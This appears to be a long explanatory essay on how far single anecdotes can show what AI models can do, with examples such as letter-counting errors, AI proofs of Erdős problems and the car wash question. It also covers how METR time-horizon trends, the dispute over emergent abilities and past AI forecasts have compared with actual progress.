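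Many of the announcements concern problems posed by Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician who left hundreds of them. Early in 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported one solution and a new database of AI attempts at these problems. Only 1% to 2% of the attempts in the database had worked.

Even a known number of attempts may not be enough to calculate a success rate. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) discusses a project in which AI screened 700 conjectures that a website listed as open, and human experts checked the results. The project produced 13 answers. Dividing 13 by 700 does not give the rate at which the AI solved open problems, because it had found some of the answers in existing papers, and nobody had confirmed that all 700 conjectures were open.

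Adamczewski and Bloom fixed the list of problems before testing. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 open problems on the website he runs, based on their interest and difficulty. Five AI models each got one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write a proof that a computer could check. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none. If GPT-6 Astra had used its full budget on every problem, the two solutions would have cost about $10,000 each.

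The announced successes still stand despite this result from September 2026. Bloom considers AI's solutions to three famous Erdős problems a "watershed moment", and a proof is correct no matter how many attempts failed before it. The low score matters to a mathematician who wants to predict how a model will do on the next hard problem. It may also understate the models' mathematical ability, since a model can find a valid argument but fail to write it in a form the checker accepts.

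A low success rate also matters less when answers are easy to check. A mathematician can automatically discard 67 failed proofs and keep the one that works, but a patient who asks a chatbot about a medicine has no such way to rule out wrong answers.

### What people infer from one answer

People usually take one example as a guide to what else the model can do, and several experiments have measured how they generalize.

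In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) use the term "human generalization function" for how people judge from a model's answer to one question how it will do on others. Participants in their online survey first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments, using questions from 79 tasks in two benchmarks.

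People did not change their estimate for most randomly chosen pairs of questions. A right answer about a television comedy, for example, should barely change anyone's view of the model's arithmetic. The researchers therefore concentrated on pairs that were likely to change people's minds, and trained a small language model to predict when that would happen. It predicted a change 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one, so one failure tends to affect people's expectations more than one success.

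People can misjudge how a model will do on one question from its answer to another, even when the two are very similar. Llama 2 correctly worked out one player's position at the end of a described football match. People who saw this became more confident that it could answer a nearly identical question about another player, but it got that one wrong.

Vafa and colleagues then compared the real answers of eight models with the confidence people would probably have in them. GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when right and wrong answers counted equally. When mistakes counted so heavily that a user would need 99% confidence before relying on the model, GPT-4 came last. They conclude that a strong model can inspire too much confidence. The evidence for this is thin, because the scores at the 99% level ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, were based on 500 sampled pairs of questions, and used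 predicted human beliefs. All eight models are now old.

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested the idea that people assume whatever is hard for a person is also hard for an AI. They mention the strawberry question as an example of how this assumption can mislead. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. People got 67% right on average and ChatGPT got 82%, but ChatGPT missed about a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty.

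The 911 participants who predicted ChatGPT's results gave it about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and a 65% chance of solving the hardest. The researchers then showed them one of ChatGPT's answers and asked them to reconsider their prediction for a hard problem. Their estimates imply that a success on a hard problem raised expectations by about 13 percentage points more than a success on an easy one. A failure on an easy problem lowered expectations by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. Both reactions were mistaken here, because a problem's difficulty for people did not predict whether ChatGPT would solve it. The first reaction may have been larger partly because participants were predicting another hard problem.

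Experience did not fully correct the mistake. In a further experiment, 117 people chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or an AI, and learned after each choice whether it had succeeded. The AI solved 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, while people solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard problems. When the AI had a name and a humanlike manner, 34% of participants ended up using it for everything. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", only 15% did.

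Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with 905 parents and expecting parents, who saw real mistakes by a chatbot that gives parenting advice. All the mistakes were equally useless, but some were easier to understand. If someone asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat doesn't help, but it is a more natural misunderstanding than advice on baby food. Of the parents who saw the more natural mistakes, 49% chose to receive a link to the chatbot instead of links to articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the stranger ones. Most of the chatbot's answers were in fact very useful.

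A later experiment did not find the expected penalty for easy mistakes. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid real money to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. It was 23 cents when the errors were on easy diagrams and 25 cents when they were on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

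One possible reason is that participants saw all ten attempts and a summary of the error rate, whereas Dreyfuss and Raux showed only one answer in their test that most resembles a viral screenshot. Anthis and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that both patterns of error were equally easy to notice. If either explanation is right, people judge an AI more sensibly when they can see its whole record. No experiment has yet compared these two ways of presenting the same errors.

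People also seem to expect an AI's abilities to rise and fall together. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that they hold on to this belief even after seeing evidence against it. It would explain why some people doubt that a chatbot can program after it miscounts the letters in a word, and why others trust its legal advice after it finishes a program. *The AI Progress Paradox*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, recalls that people once similarly assumed a computer would have to master thinking to play chess. Programmers then built good chess programs that searched through possible moves and could do nothing else.

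### Once everyone knows the question

A question that is famous because models get it wrong gradually stops working as a test. Its answer can leak into the training data, as a benchmark's answers can, and developers have an obvious reason to fix the mistake.

By December 2024, GPT-4o was giving Language Log the right number of r's in "strawberry". A reader found that the answer depended on the wording. ChatGPT answered three when asked for the "instances of the letter R", but still answered two when asked "How many Rs are in strawberry?" Language Log also asked for the number of e's in the first sentence of the Declaration of Independence, which has 50. ChatGPT went through the sentence word by word, got 10 of 71 words wrong and gave a total of 56, which did not match the sum of its own counts. When asked again, it wrote a program and got 50.

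A few months later, users of Google's developer forum tested models on a misspelling of "strawberry" with four r's. In the thread *How many rs in strawberrry*, GPT-4o and four versions of Gemini 2.0 answered three, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini correctly answered four. One of the Gemini models was also a reasoning model and went through the word letter by letter, but it left out the extra r.

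The models may have memorized "three", as these answers suggest, or they may have taken the extra r for a typo, as a person might, and answered for the usual spelling, which several of them used in their replies. Another user in the thread got a wrong answer for "strawberrry" but right answers for "strawbery", with one r missing, and "strawberrrry", with two extra. A model that had only memorized "three" would have got every one of these spellings wrong. Asking about a made-up word, or saying that the odd spelling is deliberate, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

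Once the question of how many r's are in "strawberry" became famous, a right answer showed little, because a model could give it without being able to count. ChatGPT's later trouble with "cranberry" was more informative than its success with "strawberry". A wrong answer to a famous question is still informative, because the model has failed despite many chances to learn the answer.

### What a single example can establish

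An anecdote is strongest against an absolute claim. One miscount of the letters in a word disproves the claim that a model never miscounts, and one valid AI proof of an open conjecture disproves the claim that AI can't produce new mathematics. The number of attempts doesn't matter for this purpose, as long as the example is real.

An example can also hint at how a failure happens. In the "seventeen" clip, ChatGPT spelled the word correctly and then gave the wrong total, which suggests that the error was in adding up the letters. In the forum thread, Gemini dropped a letter while spelling, and its total matched the letters it had written. These are only hints because, as *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) points out, researchers rarely know which intermediate results a task requires of a large system, or whether the system computes and uses them. The paper therefore studies networks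 trained on an artificial task whose steps were known. It found that a network could hold an intermediate result that researchers could read but that the network did not use in its final answer, much as Datta and colleagues had found with letter counts.

Sometimes an anecdote leads to a proper test. In early 2026, people were sharing chatbots' answers to the question of whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many chatbots recommended walking, even though the car has to be there. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to 53 models on behalf of Opper, a company that sells access to such models. Eleven got it right on the first try.

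*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) turned the idea into a benchmark of 1,145 questions. Each question contains numbers that prompt a calculation, but describes a plan that can't work for a hidden reason, such as using a lighter 50 metres under water. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, noticed the problem and rejected the plan 54.8% of the time, and eight models did so less than 30% of the time. Models that had failed could often state the relevant fact when the researchers asked about it without the distracting task, so many of the failures did not come from missing knowledge.

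The benchmark also shows how little one question covers. Claude Opus 4.6 got the car wash question right in all ten of Wunderlich's repeated runs but avoided only 44.5% of the traps that Wu and colleagues set. Their collection is much larger than a handful of screenshots, but it is also selective. They chose and rewrote the questions to make a strong model fail, and they state that the scores don't estimate how often such failures happen in everyday use.

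### Should a simple failure change your mind?

A model can have a high average score and still be hard to rely on. Suppose two models each make a mistake in 5 of every 100 documents, so both score 95% on a benchmark. One makes mistakes only in handwritten documents, so an employee can check those and trust the rest, but the other makes them anywhere, so the employee has to check all 100. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) makes this argument with an economic model, in which a tool with a high average is difficult to use productively if people can't tell where it will fail. A mistake on an easy question is evidence of this problem, because it happens where few people would think to check.

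Simple failures are also the ones people can catch. Anyone can count the e's in "seventeen", but an equally bad mistake in the summary of a long contract may go unnoticed for years. A failure may also reveal a gap that matters in other tasks. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) accepts that developers may soon patch any particular example, but argues that surprising failures can point to missing abilities. It discusses a model that kept producing invalid chess positions, even though it could have checked them with chess software it had already loaded. A person who kept failing would probably have tried another approach.

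One reason to discount such failures is that how easy a task is for people may have nothing to do with how easy it is for a model, as with ChatGPT and the school mathematics problems. Anthis and colleagues give the example of calculators, which are superhuman at arithmetic and useful even though they can't hold a conversation. Hardly anyone needs to know how many r's a word contains, and those who do can have the model run a program. People fail simple questions too. Of the 10,000 people in Opper's test, 28.5% chose to walk to the car wash.

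The two arguments concern different uses of a model, so a simple failure should matter more to some users than to others. A hospital that wants a voice assistant to read out doses unsupervised should worry about the "seventeen" clip, in which the assistant gave a wrong number and stuck to it after several corrections. The clip matters little to a programmer whose tests would catch a wrong number whatever its cause. Neither should use the clip to estimate how well the model writes code.

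### Checking an anecdote

Anyone who wants to know what an anecdote is worth can take these steps, most of which need only a chatbot and some patience.

1. Record the model, its settings and the date. The chatbot's own word isn't enough. In the "seventeen" clip it said that it was running on GPT-6, but an OpenAI employee replied to Husk that the voice mode used an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass questions to a stronger model and had not done so. Hidden instructions matter as well. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 got a version of the car wash question right 100 times out of 100 when its instructions told it to set out the situation and the task before answering. With the same advice inside the longer instructions of a commercial product, it was right in 0% to 30% of runs.

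2. Repeat the prompt, each time in a new conversation. The model reads its own earlier answers, so five wrong answers in one argument are not five independent failures. A commenter on Language Log in August 2024 got GPT-3.5 to agree to any number of r's up to seven by raising the number one at a time. When Wunderlich ran every model ten more times, only 5 of the 11 that had passed at first were right every time, and one of the 11 was wrong all ten times. Ten right answers out of ten are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tries without a failure.

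3. Vary the prompt. Change the wording, then the word or the numbers, and include cases that have never been famous. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, ran the car wash question on Claude Sonnet 4.5 under six conditions, 20 times each. The model was always wrong with no added instructions and right 85% of the time when told to reason in a set order. A result that appears under only one wording says more about that wording than about the model's ability.

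4. Ask how someone selected the example. Find out how many prompts the person tried, whether they would have published the opposite result, and how much help the model had. For an impressive demonstration, ask about the cost and the abandoned attempts too. If nobody can answer, treat the example as proof that the result is possible and leave the rate open.

5. Compare it with a defined sample, meaning a set of tasks that someone fixed before seeing the results. Check how they chose the tasks, since a set built to make models fail will exaggerate everyday failure rates. For GPT-4o and the letter r, Conde and colleagues' sample gives an error rate of about 15%, so the strawberry screenshots showed a fairly common mistake. Without a similar sample for GPT-Live-1, the "seventeen" clip shows that the voice mode can miscount a word and defend the answer, but not how often it does.

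## Why a few milestones do not fix a rate, and how forecasts fared

People often estimate the speed of progress from the time between a few milestones. Some of these milestones are dated anecdotes, such as Karpathy's statement that coding agents began to work in December 2025. Estimating speed this way is unreliable because a model's success on a long task can go from rare to routine while the underlying skill improves at a steady pace.

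### Fifty steps in a row

Suppose, as in the earlier 100-step example, that a single wrong step ruins a task and that mistakes are independent. A model that gets each step right with probability *p* then finishes a 50-step task with probability *p*^50. It finishes about 8% of such tasks at 95% per step, 61% at 99%, and 95% at 99.9%.

Now suppose the error rate starts at 5% and halves every six months.

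| Months | Steps right (%) | 50-step tasks finished (%) | 200-step tasks finished (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 8 | under 0.01 |
| 6 | 97.5 | 28 | 0.6 |
| 12 | 98.75 | 53 | 8 |
| 18 | 99.4 | 73 | 29 |
| 24 | 99.7 | 86 | 53 |

The pace of improvement never changes in this example, but a programmer whose tasks take 50 steps would say that agents began to work after one year, while one whose tasks take 200 steps would say after two.

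Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the longest task that a model can finish at a given success rate *s*:

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

For a 50% success rate, this gives a task length of about 14 steps at 95% accuracy per step, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Cutting the error rate to a tenth lets the model complete tasks about ten times as long. Task length can therefore grow exponentially while gains on a test of single steps shrink. If the error rate starts at 5% and keeps halving, task length roughly doubles each time, while single-step accuracy rises by 2.5 percentage points, then 1.25, then about 0.6.

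The formula assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout the task, that errors are independent, and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested models on a simple task. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each with a number. On each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But without written reasoning, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes by the 15th turn. With a constant accuracy of 99%, that chance would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50%.

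Accuracy fell as the task went on, and the researchers found two causes by replacing the models' earlier answers with invented ones. When all the invented answers were correct, accuracy on the 100th turn was still lower than at the start, so the length of the text caused some of the decline. When the invented answers contained errors, accuracy fell further. Larger models had the same problem, but reasoning models did not. Reasoning models could also do far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without a chain of thought, while its reasoning version, R1, managed more than 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. A new training method can therefore produce a real jump in the length of tasks, in addition to the apparent jumps that the formula creates.

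Errors can also cluster in certain tasks, which raises a model's success rate on long tasks. If a model gets every step wrong on one task in 20 and every step right on the others, its accuracy per step is 95%. It finishes 95% of its 50-step tasks, compared with 8% if its errors were independent. METR found that a model's repeated attempts at the same task usually have the same result, which suggests that real errors cluster to some extent.

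Self-correction changes the numbers just as much. If an agent makes a mistake on 5% of its steps but finds and repairs four fifths of them, only 1% of the steps stay wrong, and it finishes 61% of 50-step tasks. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes repairs always work and never damage anything else. But an agent can pass a milestone by getting better at checking its work, even if it makes as many mistakes as before.

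### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether large models gain some abilities suddenly. According to *Emergence* (2025), the debate intensified with a paper by Wei and colleagues, who called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. On some tasks, models scored no better than chance below a certain size and well above chance beyond it.

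In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer, and four models of increasing size get each digit right 50%, 70%, 90% and 98% of the time. If the digits are independent, the models get the whole answer right 0.1%, 3%, 35% and 82% of the time. The accuracy per digit rises fairly evenly, but on a test that gives marks only for complete answers, scores stay near zero for the first two models and then jump. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same contrast in Schaeffer and colleagues' data, where the jumps in accuracy become smooth curves when the researchers measure the probability of each token.

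A pass mark has an even stronger effect. In an example from *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a model's underlying score rises gradually, but the benchmark result is 0 until the score passes a threshold and 1 afterwards.

A finer measure does not always remove the jump, though. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Du and colleagues, tracks how models perform during training on two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU and C-Eval. Besides counting right answers, the researchers recorded the probability the model gave to the right option and the squared error of its probabilities, which can both change gradually. Both still improved abruptly once the model's loss, its error in predicting text, had fallen below a certain level.

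*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, also objects to the statistical test that Schaeffer and colleagues used to decide what counts as emergent. Four models of increasing size that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would not count as emergent under that test, though most people would call the last step a jump. The jump remains when the scores are converted to log-odds, where the first two steps are each about 0.8 and the last is 3.6.

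The two sides disagree less than the debate suggests. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) points out that Schaeffer and colleagues allowed that some jumps could be genuine, and it reports a jump in a small model that appeared in several continuous measures at once. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains only some reported jumps, and that researchers still can't tell which jumps in behaviour reflect a change in the model's internal mechanism.

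These experiments compare models of different sizes, or one model at different stages of training. Even a genuine jump between them would not show that the whole field was moving faster that month. Showing that would require measuring many models over time.

### How little two points determine

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months later. METR estimated their 50% time horizons at about 5 hours and 12 hours. That increase is log₂(12/5), or 1.26 doublings. Dividing 2.5 months by 1.26 gives a doubling time of about 2 months, which would mean 64-fold growth in a year.

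METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In the table, Opus 4.5 stays at exactly 5 hours and only the figure for Opus 4.6 changes.

| Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Doublings in 2.5 months | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 0.08 | 30 months |
| 12 hours | 1.26 | 2 months |
| 66 hours | 3.72 | 3 weeks |

METR's later figure for Opus 4.5 is 320 minutes, slightly more than 5.3 hours. With that figure, the lowest row would show no growth.

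Errors that affect both models' horizons largely cancel in the ratio between them, so the table is not a confidence interval for the doubling time. But the 5-hour figure is approximate. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* gives it an interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

Small changes in the analysis also affect the estimated growth rate. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, according to AIgazine's *Claude Opus 4.6 Sets New AI Task Time Horizon Record*. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its statistical method, and two days later Cotra gave the figure as about 12 hours. The 14.5-hour estimate would have given a doubling time of 1.6 months and growth of about 160-fold over a year instead of 64-fold.

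The same two models can also compare quite differently at another success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Opus 4.5's horizon at 80% success was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. So in December 2025 the model either set a record or showed little or no progress, depending on the success rate required.

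Finally, two points can't determine the shape of a curve. A straight line through 5 and 12 hours rises by 2.8 hours a month and reaches 40 hours after another ten months. An exponential curve through the same points reaches 384 hours by then.

### Three curves through the same record

The formula for long tasks can produce all the growth curves that forecasters argue about. If a model's error rate halves at regular intervals, the length of task it can finish grows exponentially. If the halvings speed up, or the model learns to repair nearly all its mistakes, growth is faster than exponential. But some errors, such as those caused by ambiguous instructions, may be impossible to remove. If such errors affect one step in a thousand, the model can't get past 693 steps at a 50% success rate, so growth levels off.

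The best argument for exponential growth is that a single rate describes well most of the period in which METR's horizons rose from seconds to hours, even though companies changed their models, training methods and harnesses. In its March 2025 paper, METR compared three curves on models released since 2019 and found that an exponential fit much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. That comparison covers only models released by then, and the pace since 2024 has been faster than the long-run average, so an exponential now fits best if its rate is allowed to change.

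People who expect faster-than-exponential growth can point to that change and to the growing help that AI gives its own developers. They can also cite an argument by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who estimated the doubling times for 2024 and 2025. He thinks people use much the same skills for a task of a few years as for one of a few months, so once a model has those skills, a longer task would be hardly any harder for it. He expected this to make a large difference only after models could do month-long tasks 80% of the time.

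Cotra reaches a similar conclusion from the way people organise work. Nobody can usefully divide a one-hour debugging job among several people, but companies routinely split year-long projects into pieces. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could manage a project while others worked on the pieces, and there might be no limit on the size of projects they could complete. Cotra thinks this probably won't work fully, because splitting a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task.

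The argument that progress will level off is based on its inputs, since exponential growth in spending has to end eventually. Greenblatt expected growth in computing power to start slowing around the end of the decade, and thought reinforcement learning might bring smaller returns if companies did not also improve the underlying models. Wiblin gives an extreme example of a trend that has to slow. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate as in early 2026, it would equal the world's economic output in early 2028.

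METR does not fit a levelling-off curve to its data because it has seen no sign of slowing. It also says that the early part of such a curve looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling. In a logistic curve, the standard levelling-off curve, growth slows in proportion to how much of the ceiling has been reached. At 12 hours, a curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours would be growing at 98.8% of its full rate, and one with a ceiling of 10,000 hours at 99.9%. No test of AI agents comes close to being precise enough to detect a difference that small.

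Suppose a model starts with a horizon of 12 hours, and the doubling time is initially about four months. The table gives the horizon in hours under each kind of curve.

| Curve | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 34 | 96 | 768 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 35 | 125 | about 5,000 |
| Levels off at 200 hours | 31 | 68 | 161 |

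After six months the three curves differ by much less than METR's uncertainty about Opus 4.6, but after two years the highest is about 30 times the lowest. In the second row, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before: 4 months, 3.6 months, 3.24 months and so on. These times add up to 40 months, so the horizon would become infinite in a little over three years. Nobody should take that literally, but it shows how much a modest assumption can change a forecast.

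Even an accurate trend can predict when AI will gain an ability only if the trend measures that ability. Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward*, an essay from late 2024, compares AI to a speedboat crossing the Pacific, moving very fast with a long way to go. It argues that people test AI on tasks that are easy to check and leave out those it can't attempt, such as running a classroom or troubleshooting a struggling team. A reader replied that many of the essay's examples depend more on access to information and on authority than on intelligence. That criticism of the examples is fair, but the argument still applies to METR's chart, which can't show when AI will be able to do work that METR doesn't test.

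### Forecasts that were too slow

Cotra published a forecast for METR's chart on 14 January 2026. Her median for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. She started from the long-run trend, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and raised her estimate because progress might have sped up.

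The result for Opus 4.6 came out in February. Of the 19 software tasks in METR's data that would take a person more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. By 5 March, Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Her new guess for the task length at which they would fail half the time was more than 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

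METR's old tasks could not settle this, so outsiders have tried other methods. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* converts scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index into time horizons. It estimates 20 hours for Claude Opus 4.8 and 34 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, from April. If the conversion is about right, Mythos Preview passed Cotra's median three months after the forecast. The November reports of agents finishing a week's work also suggest that her median was too low, but they don't show whether 100 hours was a better guess.

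Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looked at many more forecasts. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, had argued in a March 2025 article that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030. In October 2026 he compared the numbers in that article, a survey of AI researchers, the public statements of company leaders and his own August 2025 forecasts for LEAP with what had happened since. LEAP is a panel that collects predictions about AI from experts, the public and superforecasters, who are people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events.

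| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
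| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, and that AI experts had done better but still expected progress to be too slow. Company leaders were the main group that expected too much, though only slightly. If they said something would happen in six months, it tended to happen in six to 18 months.

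Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems. Their median answer was about 2054. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert on the panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or help substantially, by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these problems, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026.

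Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster pace would last, so many of his forecasts fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought in percentage points, so he overlooked that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can take as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved.

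His review is informal. He chose which forecasts to discuss, including his own, and did not give each group an overall score on a common set of questions. Of his own five formal forecasts, three fell within the range he had given and two predicted much slower progress than occurred. Most of the questions also depend on the general pace of AI progress, so a group that misjudged that pace would be wrong on nearly all of them. The review is good evidence that forecasters expected too little progress between early 2025 and late 2026, but weaker evidence of how the groups would rank in another period.

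A larger group did much better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people who answered a survey around the end of 2024. Cotra came third among them. The group was unusually bullish, with half expecting that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems, they predicted a score of 1.1 and the result was 1.13. The forecasts were too low for computer use (60% against 72.6%) and cybersecurity competitions (62% against 82%), and too high for SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to public software (88% against 80.9%).

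The same forecasters were right about benchmarks but far too low on revenue and too high on public concern about technology. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI attributes part of this gap to an outdated starting figure in the survey. The forecasters also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

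Simple trend lines have some successes too. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) recalls that people who extended the lines on graphs had long predicted that AI would match the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on its benchmark. De Neufville, who had written a year earlier that language models still couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, changed his mind (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). But AI models, like people, can underestimate the pace of progress. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 dated scientific advances 9.5 months too late on average.

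### Forecasts that were too fast

In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, or by September at the latest. That did not happen. In July 2026, ten months after the deadline, Wiblin reported that, according to Anthropic, Claude was writing 80% of the company's own code. Amodei's forecast was about code in general, and it had still not quite come true even at the company with the most reason to use Claude.

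AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records the most prominent public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five, and only one had come true, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four that failed were Amodei's prediction about code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year, and Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete.

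The ledger's one success in five sounds much worse than Todd's verdict that company leaders were slightly too optimistic, partly because the two measure different things. The ledger counts a prediction as missed whether it comes true a month late or not for decades, while Todd considers how late it was. Altman's prediction shows the difference, since many programmers began handing work to agents in the last weeks of 2025. The ledger also selects prominent predictions, which favours bold ones, and Hinton's dates from 2016.

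Some careful forecasters were too optimistic about 2025. Greenblatt had seen reasonably good arguments that models might reach an 8-hour horizon by the middle of the year, as companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning. In August 2025 GPT-5 reached about 2 hours 17 minutes. Greenblatt noted that progress had been only a little faster than the historical rate, and that the data could reflect a single jump in April followed by a return to the old pace.

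Greenblatt accordingly lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and he expected horizons to double roughly every 170 days over the next two years. So far, they have grown faster than that. METR's version 1.1 gave GPT-5 a horizon of 3.6 hours, which at that pace would have grown to about 7.5 hours by February 2026. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, though the bottom of its interval was below 7.5. The 8-hour horizon that Greenblatt had hoped for in the summer of 2025 arrived about half a year late, shortly after he had concluded that progress would be slower.

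The boldest forecasts are still unresolved. In a January 2025 speech quoted in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, Amodei said that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but puts the chance of such powerful AI by early 2027 at around 6%. In November 2026, no model met the standard for an employee in Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work, which makes Amodei's earlier date of 2026 look very unlikely.

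### Should new forecasts go higher?

Even if most forecasters have expected too little, raising their latest forecast may not make it more accurate. Muehlhauser (2016) studied past predictions about AI because some people made the opposite argument, that the field had been over-hyped so often that its current forecasts were probably too optimistic as well. Anyone who had mechanically lowered forecasts for that reason would have made worse predictions over the following decade.

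Forecasts have erred in both directions, and some have been about right. In 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, looking back after ChatGPT appeared, judged their predictions "just right" overall. The 2025 survey was roughly right on benchmarks, while Greenblatt's expectations were first too high and then too low.

A long list of underestimates is also weaker evidence than it seems. Ten unrelated forecasts, each equally likely to be too high or too low, will all be too low about once in a thousand times. But if all ten depend on one guess about the pace of AI progress, they will all be too low whenever that guess is, which is half the time. Todd's list is much closer to the second case. Sarma and colleagues complain that the field has too few resolved forecasts to tell how well calibrated anyone is. They also report that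 rewording a question about human-level AI, without changing the definition, can move experts' answers by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the 13-year shift between two recent surveys.

Forecasters, including Todd and Cotra, have already revised their forecasts. The AI Futures Project, which published the fast-moving scenario *AI 2027*, moved one author's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. One reason it gave was the switch to METR's version 1.1, which showed faster growth partly because the tasks had changed. Revising such a forecast again to predict faster progress, because earlier forecasts underestimated progress, would count the same evidence twice.

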